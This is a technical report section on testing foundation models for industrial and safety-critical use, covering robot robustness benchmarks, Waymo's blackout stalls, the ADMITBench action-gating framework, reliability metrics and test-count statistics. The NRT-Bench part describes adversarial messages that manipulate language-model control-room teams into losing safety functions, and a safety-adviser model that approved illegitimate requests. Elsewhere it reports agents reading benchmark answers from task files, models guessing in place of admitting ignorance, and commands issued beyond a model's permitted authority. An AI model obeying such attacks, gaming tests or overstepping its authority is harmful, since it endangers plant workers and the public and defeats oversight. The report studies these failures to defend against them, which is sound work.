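Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, extended the tests to faults inside the robot's control loop. They ran seven models on the 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 disturbances, one at a time and at three strengths, for a total of 93,800 runs including the undisturbed ones. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs, and kept between 50% and 65% of that success when disturbed. These are five of the most harmful disturbances:

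| Disturbance | Three strengths | Success kept, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image blocked | 10%, 20%, 40% of the image | 33% | 23% to 44% |
| Random error in the reported gripper position and angle | 1, 3, 5 cm and 5, 10, 15 degrees | 39% | 29% to 51% |
| Motion blur | 5, 9, 15 pixels | 46% | 2% to 69% |
| Delayed commands | 1, 3, 5 steps | 48% | 42% to 59% |
| Irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 1, 2, 3 clauses | 49% | 0.4% to 72% |

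Delaying commands lowered every model's success rate, and a five-step delay reduced it to between 16% and 45% of the rate without delay. A robot that passes its accuracy tests on an idle processor could therefore fail when a busy processor delays its commands. Dropping up to a fifth of the commands did less harm than delaying them.

Other disturbances affected some models much more than others. Under the strongest motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 2% of its usual success rate and TBD-VLA kept about 68%. When the researchers removed all data about the robot's own position, three models almost always failed, while the other four did about as well as when only a little of it was missing. A company can use such results to choose a model that tolerates the faults its robots are likely to have.

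Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5% of its undisturbed level. This is hard to reconcile with Fei's conclusion that the model largely ignores its instructions, because a model that ignored them completely would also ignore the extra clause. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, or the longer text may have disrupted its input in some other way. In either case, a model that appears to ignore wording in one test may still fail when the wording is unusual.

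The overall figures of 50% to 65% may be too pessimistic. Even the least harmful of the 22 disturbances, which added a few irrelevant objects, reduced the models' success rates by 22% on average, and motion blur reduced TBD-VLA's success rate by about the same amount at all three strengths. But Guo and colleagues found that π0 lost less than 3 percentage points to irrelevant objects, blur or lighting. Something other than the disturbances may have lowered the scores in all of LIBERO-MOR's disturbed runs. The comparison between disturbances is probably more reliable than the size of the losses.

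### How much the settings matter

Results for the same model vary enormously between tests. The table compares two models that appear in all three benchmarks.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks, run by Fei and colleagues | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Original LIBERO tasks, run by Chen and colleagues | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus, changed conditions | 69.6% | 42.9% |
| LIBERO-MOR, disturbed runs | 48.6% | 39.7% |
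| VLA-GAUGE, new tasks without disturbances | 24.3% | 23.6% |

UniVLA's scores differ by 16 points even on the original tasks. Chen and colleagues gave every model the same time limit and chunk length, which may not have suited all of them.

The lowest scores come from VLA-GAUGE (Xiao et al., October 2026), which tested 12 models on 270 new scenes. SimpleVLA-RL has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO but scored only 8.0% on these scenes. On average, the models succeeded in 32.9% of runs when the new tasks resembled their training data and in 7.2% when the tasks had unfamiliar objects, layouts or instructions. π0.5, a successor to π0, did best, with 57.0% overall.

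Xiao and colleagues also combined disturbances to the images, the layout of the scene and the robot's control. The models kept an average of 16.5% of their undisturbed performance when disturbances came from one of these categories, and 2.9% when they came from all three. The researchers chose combinations that sharply reduced the performance of two of the better models, so these figures reflect a severe stress test rather than ordinary conditions. But Fei and colleagues also found that pairs of changes did more harm than their separate effects would predict.

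Real disturbances often share a cause, just as the delays in the robot arm's latency budget do. For example, low evening sun can create glare and deep shadows at the same time. Engineers should list and test the plausible combinations at their site, because good results on each disturbance separately don't show that a model can handle them together.

### Can training make the models robust?

Supporters of VLAs can reply that these failures reflect narrow training data, and that developers can train for robustness. Guo and colleagues did this with RobustVLA, a training method that they applied mainly to π0. It minimises the sum of three errors:

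L(A, o) + λ₁ · max L(A + δ, o) + λ₂ · max L(A, ω(o))

Here, L measures how badly the model reproduces a demonstrated movement A from an observation o. The first term is the ordinary training loss. For the second, the program searches for the small change δ to the movement that increases the model's error most, and trains on it. For the third, it alters the images or the instruction with a disturbance ω that doesn't change the task, so the model should still produce the same movement. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were both 1.

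The method also has to decide which disturbance to practise. At each training step it picks the one with the highest value of

r + α√(log n / m)

where r is how much the disturbance increases the error, n is the number of training steps so far, m is how often the program has already used this disturbance, and α sets the weight of the second term. This favours disturbances that are harmful or that the program has rarely tried. Without this rule, average success under disturbance was 7.3 points lower.

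| Disturbance | π0 | π0 with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Random noise in the images | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| Constant offset in the movements | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise in the movements | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| External force on the robot | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 disturbances | 62.6% | 76.6% |

After training, the model handled bad images much better and performed almost as well as before in undisturbed runs. Errors in its movements remained a serious problem. Training did not include external force, and performance under it improved by less than 4 points, which suggests that robustness to disturbances included in training carries over only partly to new ones.

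Fei and colleagues also got uneven results when they retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Its success rate with changed camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with changed starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Developers therefore seem able to fix the camera problem with more varied training data, while the starting-pose problem may need a different model or method.

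Training on single changes also prepares a model poorly for combinations. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on combined changes and raised its robustness score by 31.8 points on scenes it had not trained on. Training on data from LIBERO-Plus, which contain one change at a time, raised the score by 10.9 points. The test used only 11 scenes, so the exact difference is uncertain.

### From simulation to a real arm

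Simulation lets researchers repeat the same task thousands of times and change one thing at a time, which would be slow and sometimes dangerous with real equipment. But the LIBERO results come from household tasks on a simulated arm, with simplified contact between objects and each attempt scored as either a success or a failure. The tested models were publicly available, and none of these four studies tested Gemini Robotics 2.5. Models trained on more varied data may do better, as π0.5 did, but a real workplace may contain changes that nobody simulated.

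Guo and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on a real robot arm with four tasks, including picking up a bowl and putting bread on a plate. They interfered with the motor calibration and the communication link, changed the lighting, added objects, and used speech recognition on unusual spoken instructions. They altered the camera images in software.

After training on 25 demonstrations per task, all the models succeeded every time without disturbances. On the first task, π0 succeeded 37.5% of the time with disturbances, so its fragility was not limited to the simulator. In some failures, the gripper knocked the bowl over. With 100 demonstrations, π0's success rate rose to 65%, while RobustVLA's rose from 92.5% to 95%.

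These results support training for robustness, but a 95% success rate on one task means two failures in 40 trials. The researchers also left out external forces because these forces could have damaged the robot. A factory would need to test them safely, since people and objects will bump into its robots. A separate filter can block dangerous movements, but it does not ensure that the robot finishes its job.

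### Waymo cars in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company's product director told a city hearing that the cars handled the signals well at first. But by evening, the requests for confirmation had overloaded the remote workers, and cars stood waiting in the road.

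*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's disclosure that its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. About 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews at two fires. Emergency dispatchers spent over two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

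A foundation model was probably involved in the driving, but little suggests that it caused the problem. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the models in its cars as smaller versions trained from a large foundation model, with a separate program that checks the routes they propose. Waymo attributes the long stops to its confirmation rule and the backlog of requests, not to misread signals. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the problem a failure of operational management (Fortune, 2025).

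Stopping at a dark junction is usually safe for one car, but hundreds of cars stopping at once blocked the people responding to the emergency. The remote workers were an adequate backup only if requests arrived at different times, and the power cut made many cars need help together. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this weakness. The reactor has the same weakness if one fire can disable several of its protection layers.

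Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. By March 2026 it had also trained more hotline staff and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The company declined to say how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the backup could handle another emergency.

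Construction zones and flooded streets have since caused trouble. Nearly 4,000 robotaxis were recalled in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California ordered Waymo off its freeways after more encounters with construction zones (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The company then stopped freeway driving throughout the US (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In the same week, it paused its San Francisco service because cars had become stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

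Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over more than 100 million miles. Even if that distance is enough to support the comparison, it is weak evidence of how the cars would handle a citywide emergency, which may have occurred on only a few days of that driving. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). San Francisco's agencies have asked the state to make companies write emergency plans and test them in exercises, including some on the road. A factory whose robots all depend on one cloud model could run a similar exercise by disconnecting them all at once and checking where they stop, what they block and how long staff take to clear the way.

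## Testing language models as plant advisers and operators

Unlike robot tests, which score actions, many tests of industrial language models score only answers. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tests commonly check whether a model can name a fault, explain a sensor's behaviour or find technical information. A plant adviser also has to recommend an action, which can be unacceptable even when the diagnosis is correct. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, for example, the language models often intervened when they should have done nothing, even though one of them was very good at diagnosis.

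Conversely, a model that cannot explain a rising temperature may still give the right advice, such as postponing a production increase and calling an engineer.

### How ADMITBench judges an action

Researchers at the company Refiant and Imperial College London published ADMITBench, a framework for testing recommended actions, in August 2026. It turns each response into an action record with fixed fields, including the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and its sources, the checks already made, the model's confidence, and a way to recover if the action goes wrong.

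The record also contains the model's authority, which has three levels:

- **Advisory.** The model may explain a problem, recommend checks and suggest that someone else take over. It may not issue commands to equipment.
- **Supervised.** The model may propose limited corrective actions, which a person must approve.
- **Constrained autonomous.** The model may choose from a fixed list of actions within set operating limits.

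Poor data or abnormal conditions can lower this authority during an incident. A model cannot raise it by arguing that the emergency requires more.

A conventional program then compares the record with a profile of the plant's equipment, hazards and procedures. The record must pass five checks, which cover its completeness, its evidence, its treatment of the hazard, the model's permission to act and the physical consequences. The program judges the record without a second language model, so the same record always gets the same verdict.

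Only records that pass all five gates receive a score:

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

s₁ to s₄ measure how well the record did on evidence, hazard, permission and consequences, and s₅ measures how useful the action is compared with other acceptable ones. ADMITBench gives no score to a record that fails a gate. If a failed gate counted as zero instead, a model could order an action it had no permission to take and still score 0.80.

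### A cooling loss, gate by gate

Misra and colleagues mention a reactor that loses its cooling as a case where a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad recommendation. The following details are illustrative and use the reactor from the earlier examples, where a runaway can no longer be stopped four minutes after the cooling fails.

The temperature is rising, and the plant's software has flagged the cooling-water flow meter as faulty. A model authorized only to advise correctly diagnoses a loss of cooling. It cites the flow meter as evidence and, 90 seconds after the failure, issues a command to close the feed and start backup cooling.

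| Gate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Is the record complete, and does the equipment exist? | Pass |
| Evidence | Are the readings current and trustworthy? | Fail: the flow meter is faulty |
| Hazard | Does the model understand the danger well enough to justify the action? | Pass: it identifies the risk of a runaway |
| Permission | Do the model's authority and the procedure allow the action? | Fail: an adviser may not issue commands |
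| Consequences | Does the plant stay within its safe limits? | Fail: the action comes too late |

The last failure occurs because the feed closure and backup cooling need three minutes to take effect. They would work after four and a half minutes, half a minute too late. The reactor's conventional trip should have acted by then, but the test scores only the model's recommendation.

A better response would have come within the first minute, citing the temperature probes, warning of a probable cooling loss and asking the operator to start the emergency procedure. ADMITBench accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks the authority to act. A test that rewarded only corrective actions would favour models that intervene too often.

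These cautious answers can still fail. Sending a technician to verify the flow meter, for example, would take longer than the minute available. The plant profile sets the period over which the program checks for harm, so an answer that avoids harm for only the next few seconds cannot pass.

ADMITBench is so far a framework with two plant profiles, one for a cooled reactor and one for a distillation column, and its white paper contains no model results. The same team wrote both profiles. The cases are public, so future models may train on them. A plant would have to write its own profile, and any mistake in the profile's procedures or limits could lead to a wrong verdict.

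### Why the same question can get different answers

ADMITBench gives a fixed record the same verdict every time, but a model may produce a different record on each run, mainly because of sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "hold" has a probability of 0.6 and "close" has 0.4 as the first token, about two runs in five will begin with "close".

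Developers can often set a model's temperature to zero so that it always picks the most probable token, but its outputs can still vary. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute this to rounding, changes in the number of requests a server processes together, and the varying order of its calculations.

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate:

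(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

A cloud server combines requests from many customers into batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. This usually changes the results only slightly. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change can affect which one the program picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. The same question from a plant could therefore get different answers depending on how many other customers' requests the server is handling.

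Running the model on the plant's own hardware with a fixed batch size can remove some of this variation, but the model can still make the same mistake every time.

### How to measure repeatability

The basic method is to run each test case several times under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated

consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and only 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five.

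Two advisers can both be right 80% of the time and still differ greatly on this measure. Suppose one always succeeds on 80 of 100 cases and always fails on the other 20. Its consistency is 1, and engineers can identify those 20 cases and avoid using it for them. An adviser that succeeds four times in five on every case has a consistency of 0.36, and no case is safe to give it. Five runs are only a rough check, because an agent that succeeds nine times in ten still has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

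Rabanser and colleagues also found that the agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. The order often makes no difference in office work, but opening a vessel before releasing its pressure is dangerous.

Consistency is one of the study's four dimensions of reliability. The others are:

- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when software tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
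- **Predictability:** how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are. This is narrower than the usual meaning of safety.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

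### Did reliability rise with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, none of them in a plant. The researchers concluded that two years of large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The table compares two of the agents. Its figures are averages over both sets of tasks and come from the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

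| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The more accurate agent was clearly more reliable overall, but about four-fifths of the difference came from predictability, and that score rises almost automatically with accuracy. It is calculated as

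predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claimed to be 100% certain would get a score equal to its accuracy. For the most accurate agent that would be 0.80, and it actually scored 0.81.

The AUROC is more useful to an operator. Here it is the probability that an agent was more confident on a successful task than on a failed one. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, so its confidence would hardly have helped an operator decide which answers to check. Another agent, with an accuracy of 74.6%, scored 0.75. An operator who wants warnings of error might prefer the second agent even though it makes more mistakes.

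Most agents handled simulated tool failures well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions. Results also depended on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one set of tasks and 0.61 on the other. A plant therefore needs to repeat these measurements with its own procedures and with questions in its operators' own words.

A test also has to prevent the agent from accessing the answers. The Princeton team found that its agents could read some correct answers from a file stored with the task or look them up online, and fixed these problems before publishing its final results.

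### How often leading models guess

A model's stated confidence is of little use if the model answers questions when it lacks the necessary information. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, tests for this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, instead of saying it does not know, on questions it cannot answer correctly. Most tests do not penalise wrong answers, which encourages developers to build models that always guess.

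When they do not know an answer, even some of the strongest current models guess more often than they admit it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November.

OpenAI's models have improved considerably, but not steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra.

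A model that rarely guesses when it doesn't know the answer may know less than another model but still give fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, or about 24 questions. A second model answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest, or 5 questions. The second is probably the better plant adviser, because an operator can look up a missing value but may act on an invented one.

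These are general-knowledge questions, so the rates may differ when a model can search a plant's documents. Engineers can measure the rate for such a model by asking it about details missing from the documents, such as the setting of a valve that the drawings omit, and counting how often it makes up a value.

### Five model-run operators under attack

A model in a control room may also receive messages from people who want to cause harm. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to such messages in a simulated nuclear control room.

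Five copies of the same model made up the operating team: a senior operator in command, one operator each for the reactor, the turbine and the field equipment, and an independent safety adviser. The simulated plant had six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core and containing radioactivity. In each session, a simulated attacker could send up to ten messages, and the attack succeeded if the plant lost any of the six functions. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, so the result did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the text.

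Some protection was always active. A fixed program blocked forbidden actions and sent those with a large impact to a simulated human for approval.

In the main comparison, the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Share of sessions | Attacks that defeated only this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
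| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |

Lee and colleagues call these frontier models, but all four are small, relatively cheap models. Larger ones may do better.

### Would a team of different models be safer?

Most of the successful attacks defeated only one of the four models. Of the 149 attacks, 37 defeated one model, 11 defeated two, 2 defeated three and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues suggest that a panel of different models could be much safer than a single model. If every action had required all four models to agree, the panel could at best have stopped all 50 successful attacks.

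However, when failure rates are low, few failures overlap by chance. If the four models had failed independently at these rates, about 55 attacks would have defeated at least one model, and probably none would have defeated all four. The results therefore do not show that one model is strong where another is weak. Each model also ran with only one random seed, and might have failed in different sessions with another.

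If models failed independently, a second model could still catch many of the first one's errors. But requiring agreement can also be dangerous, because a panel that blocked a necessary action could cause the loss it was meant to prevent. The plant developed a coolant leak in 94 of the 149 sessions, and operators have to act quickly to control a leak. Lee and colleagues also point out that a panel costs more, takes longer and lets attackers target its weakest member.

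### Defences that help in one case and not in another

In a separate experiment, the researchers generated new attacks against two of the models and varied the defences. They switched ten additional safeguards, such as a second approval for important actions, all on or all off, and ran the team with and without the safety adviser. Each figure below is the share of attacks that succeeded, out of about 72.

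| Plant state | Additional safeguards | GPT-5.4 mini, without → with adviser | Claude Haiku 4.5, without → with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | 26.4% → 18.1% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Normal | On | 20.8% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | Off | 23.6% → 40.3% | 40.8% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | On | 29.2% → 29.2% | 44.4% → 33.3% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the second row, where the adviser almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini but increased them for Claude Haiku 4.5. The adviser used the same model as the rest of the team, and in the logs the Claude version approved many illegitimate requests that the GPT version rejected, which may explain the difference.

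Each percentage is based on only 72 attacks, so chance could easily explain a difference of up to about 15 percentage points. The increase for Claude Haiku 4.5 is therefore weak evidence that the adviser did harm, although it makes a benefit as large as GPT-5.4 mini's very unlikely. The evidence of harm is stronger for GPT-5.4 mini during a coolant leak with the additional safeguards off, when adding the adviser raised the share of successful attacks from 23.6% to 40.3%. A defence that works in normal operation may thus fail in an emergency, even with the same model.

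Across all eight combinations, attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are about two and four times those in the replay test (12.1% and 8.7%), where GPT-5.4 mini was the more vulnerable model. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers selected the 149 recordings. But recorded attacks also cannot adapt to the model they face, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more often than in the replay test.

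The simulator is an abstract, text-based model with 14 process variables, so it is better suited to studying how the team makes decisions than how a real reactor would behave. None of the rates can be used as a probability of failure on demand, because nobody knows how often a plant would face such attacks or how skilled the attackers would be.

For the example reactor, engineers should test the exact combination of model, instructions and safeguards they intend to use, both in normal operation and during a cooling loss. They should also run the same scenarios without hostile messages to measure how often the model causes problems when it is not under attack. The conventional trip should accept no input from the model or from anyone who can send the model messages, so that a successful attack on the model cannot disable the trip.

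## Working out how much testing a reliability claim needs

The reactor's trip function may fail in at most 1 of 200 demands. To support that limit by testing alone, engineers need several hundred realistic trials without a failure, and stricter limits require far more. Most published tests of foundation models are too small for this, and many differ from real use in ways that more tests cannot correct.

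### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time the plant needs it. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, engineers run enough tests that a system this bad would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is roughly 3/p. For the trip, p is 0.005 and n is 598.

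If one test fails, the engineers can keep the system and continue testing. They then have to count both ways in which a bad system could get this far, with no failures or with exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For the trip, this gives 947 tests. If they repair the system instead, it becomes a new system and the count restarts at zero.

| Claim | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure | Years at one demand in ten years, no failure |
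|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (weakest SIL 1) | 29 | 46 | 290 |
| 1 in 100 (weakest SIL 2) | 299 | 473 | 2,990 |
| 1 in 200 (the reactor's trip) | 598 | 947 | 5,980 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the trip's logic alone; weakest SIL 3) | 2,995 | 4,742 | 29,950 |
| 1 in 10,000 (weakest SIL 4) | 29,956 | 47,437 | 299,560 |

The last column assumes that the company waits for real cooling losses at a single plant. More frequent losses would not shorten the wait. If a new controller caused a cooling loss every year, demands would come ten times as often, but the trip would need a PFD of 0.0005, so the wait would still be about 6,000 years.

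For functions in constant use, the same calculation uses operating hours. A robot's speed limiter at SIL 2 may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, so testing that claim takes about 3 million failure-free hours. That is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or about three and a half years for a hundred.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the system is good enough. If a supplier tested 20 versions of a model, all slightly less reliable than required, one would pass on average. A company should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tried.

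### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues contrast this target with the average success rates common in AI research. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the target, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 342,000 years without a catastrophic failure.

The classic paper on this problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993). They considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

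They also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to correct each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first correction, 0.0026 after the third and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even less reliable for a foundation model, because retraining can introduce new errors while removing old ones.

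The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs every second, independent failures would give the system a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, that probability could be as high as 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable systems, nobody can test long enough to rule out such shared failures.

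Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they explain that they had also considered good engineering practice and combinations of different evidence. Combined evidence supported stronger claims, but these often remained several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for, and they reject the common reading of their work that nobody can demonstrate a PFD below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

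### The calculation for cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study by the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

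That is the most favourable case. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet. Claims about more common events need much less driving. Showing that the cars cause no more reported injuries than human drivers would take 3.9 million injury-free miles.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate low death rates by test-driving before they release a car. This conclusion depends partly on fleet size. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list. But a fleet that large would already expose the public to the risk the test is meant to measure.

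### Assumptions that foundation models strain

The formula is valid only if the tests are a random sample of real use, are independent of each other and are run on the system that will operate. Someone also has to judge each result correctly. Conventional trip logic can come close to these conditions, but foundation models make all of them harder to meet.

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases that researchers often choose for variety or difficulty rather than frequency. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that real driving is too varied to cover exhaustively. A random sample doesn't have to cover everything, but engineers must know how often each kind of situation arises, and they rarely know this for an operator's free-form questions or a humanoid robot's surroundings. Attacks have no natural frequency, because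 attackers repeat whatever works.

Public benchmark cases may also be in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers could pass thousands of tests and still fail on new cases.

Independence is easy to lose when engineers create tests from existing recordings. Suppose they have 50 recordings of cooling losses and make 12 slightly different versions of each, which gives 600 tests. If the model always gives the same result for all 12 versions of a recording, they have only 50 independent tests. Passing them all supports a PFD claim of about 0.06 at best, which is 12 times the limit for the trip.

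Finally, the tested version may not stay in use for long. If a supplier updates its model every three months and a plant loses cooling once every ten years on average, the chance of even one real demand on any given version is about 1 in 40.

### What 500 benchmark episodes show

Suppose a vision-language-action model succeeds in 475 of 500 simulated episodes (95%). If the episodes are independent and representative, the model's true failure rate is probably between 3% and 7%. This is good evidence that it usually completes these tasks.

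Twenty-five failures in 500 episodes are strong evidence that the model would not meet a limit of 1 failure in 200, if every failed task counts toward the limit. A system that just met this limit would average 2.5 failures in 500 episodes and would almost never have 25. Running more episodes would make the estimate of the failure rate more precise but would not lower the rate itself.

Engineers would have to check all 500 episodes, including the successful ones, to find out how often the robot does something dangerous. If they found no dangerous events, they could use the formula to claim a probability below 0.6% per episode. At one task a minute, the robot could still cause a dangerous event about every three hours, whereas SIL 2 permits one in a million hours.

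The failures may also be concentrated in a few tasks. If the 500 episodes are 50 attempts at each of ten tasks, all 25 failures could come from a single task that the robot fails half the time. Ten tasks are also a very small sample of the tasks a factory might need. SimpleVLA-RL's near-perfect score on LIBERO, for example, did not carry over to new scenes.

Other encouraging results come from even fewer trials. Even if Alhazmi's 39 successful runs in a simulated chemical plant were a random sample of real disturbances, they would support only the claim that the failure probability is below 7.4%. Solving all 191 tasks in the study by Rabanser and colleagues would lower that limit to about 1.6%, and repeating the same tasks would not enlarge the sample.

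### Simulating the demands

The reactor's company can simulate cooling losses instead of waiting 6,000 years for real ones. If each simulation takes ten minutes, 598 of them take about 100 hours, and the 2,995 tests for the logic alone take three weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing can work when a system rarely receives an input and engineers can test it much faster than real time. They object to it for systems such as flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

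Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. The trip is a good candidate because it has one clear task and the reliability claimed for it is moderate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way.

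Simulation can let testers run enormous numbers of cases, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main uncertainty then is whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are correct. If the simulated probe never freezes, even a million tests won't show how the system handles a frozen probe. For a camera-based robot, the simulator also has to reproduce light, contact and human behaviour, which is much harder than calculating a reactor's temperature.

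### Sampling rare events on purpose

Random tests waste most of their effort on easy cases. Engineers can include more of the dangerous ones and correct for this afterwards by giving each test a weight:

w = frequency in real use / frequency in the test

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose one cooling loss in 1,000 coincides with a frozen temperature probe, and a model in charge of the trip fails in 40% of those cases. A random set of 3,000 tests would include about three frozen-probe cases and have a 30% chance of revealing no such failure. If engineers instead give 1,500 of the 3,000 tests a frozen probe, they should see about 600 failures. Frozen probes occur in 0.001 of real cooling losses but 0.5 of these tests, so each failure gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure probability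 from this one kind of fault is then 600 × 0.002 / 3,000 = 0.0004, which is 40% of the 0.001 allowed for the logic.

The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency. If the probe is frozen in one cooling loss in 200, the same test results give a failure probability of 0.002, twice the limit for the logic. The estimate also omits any danger that nobody has thought of.

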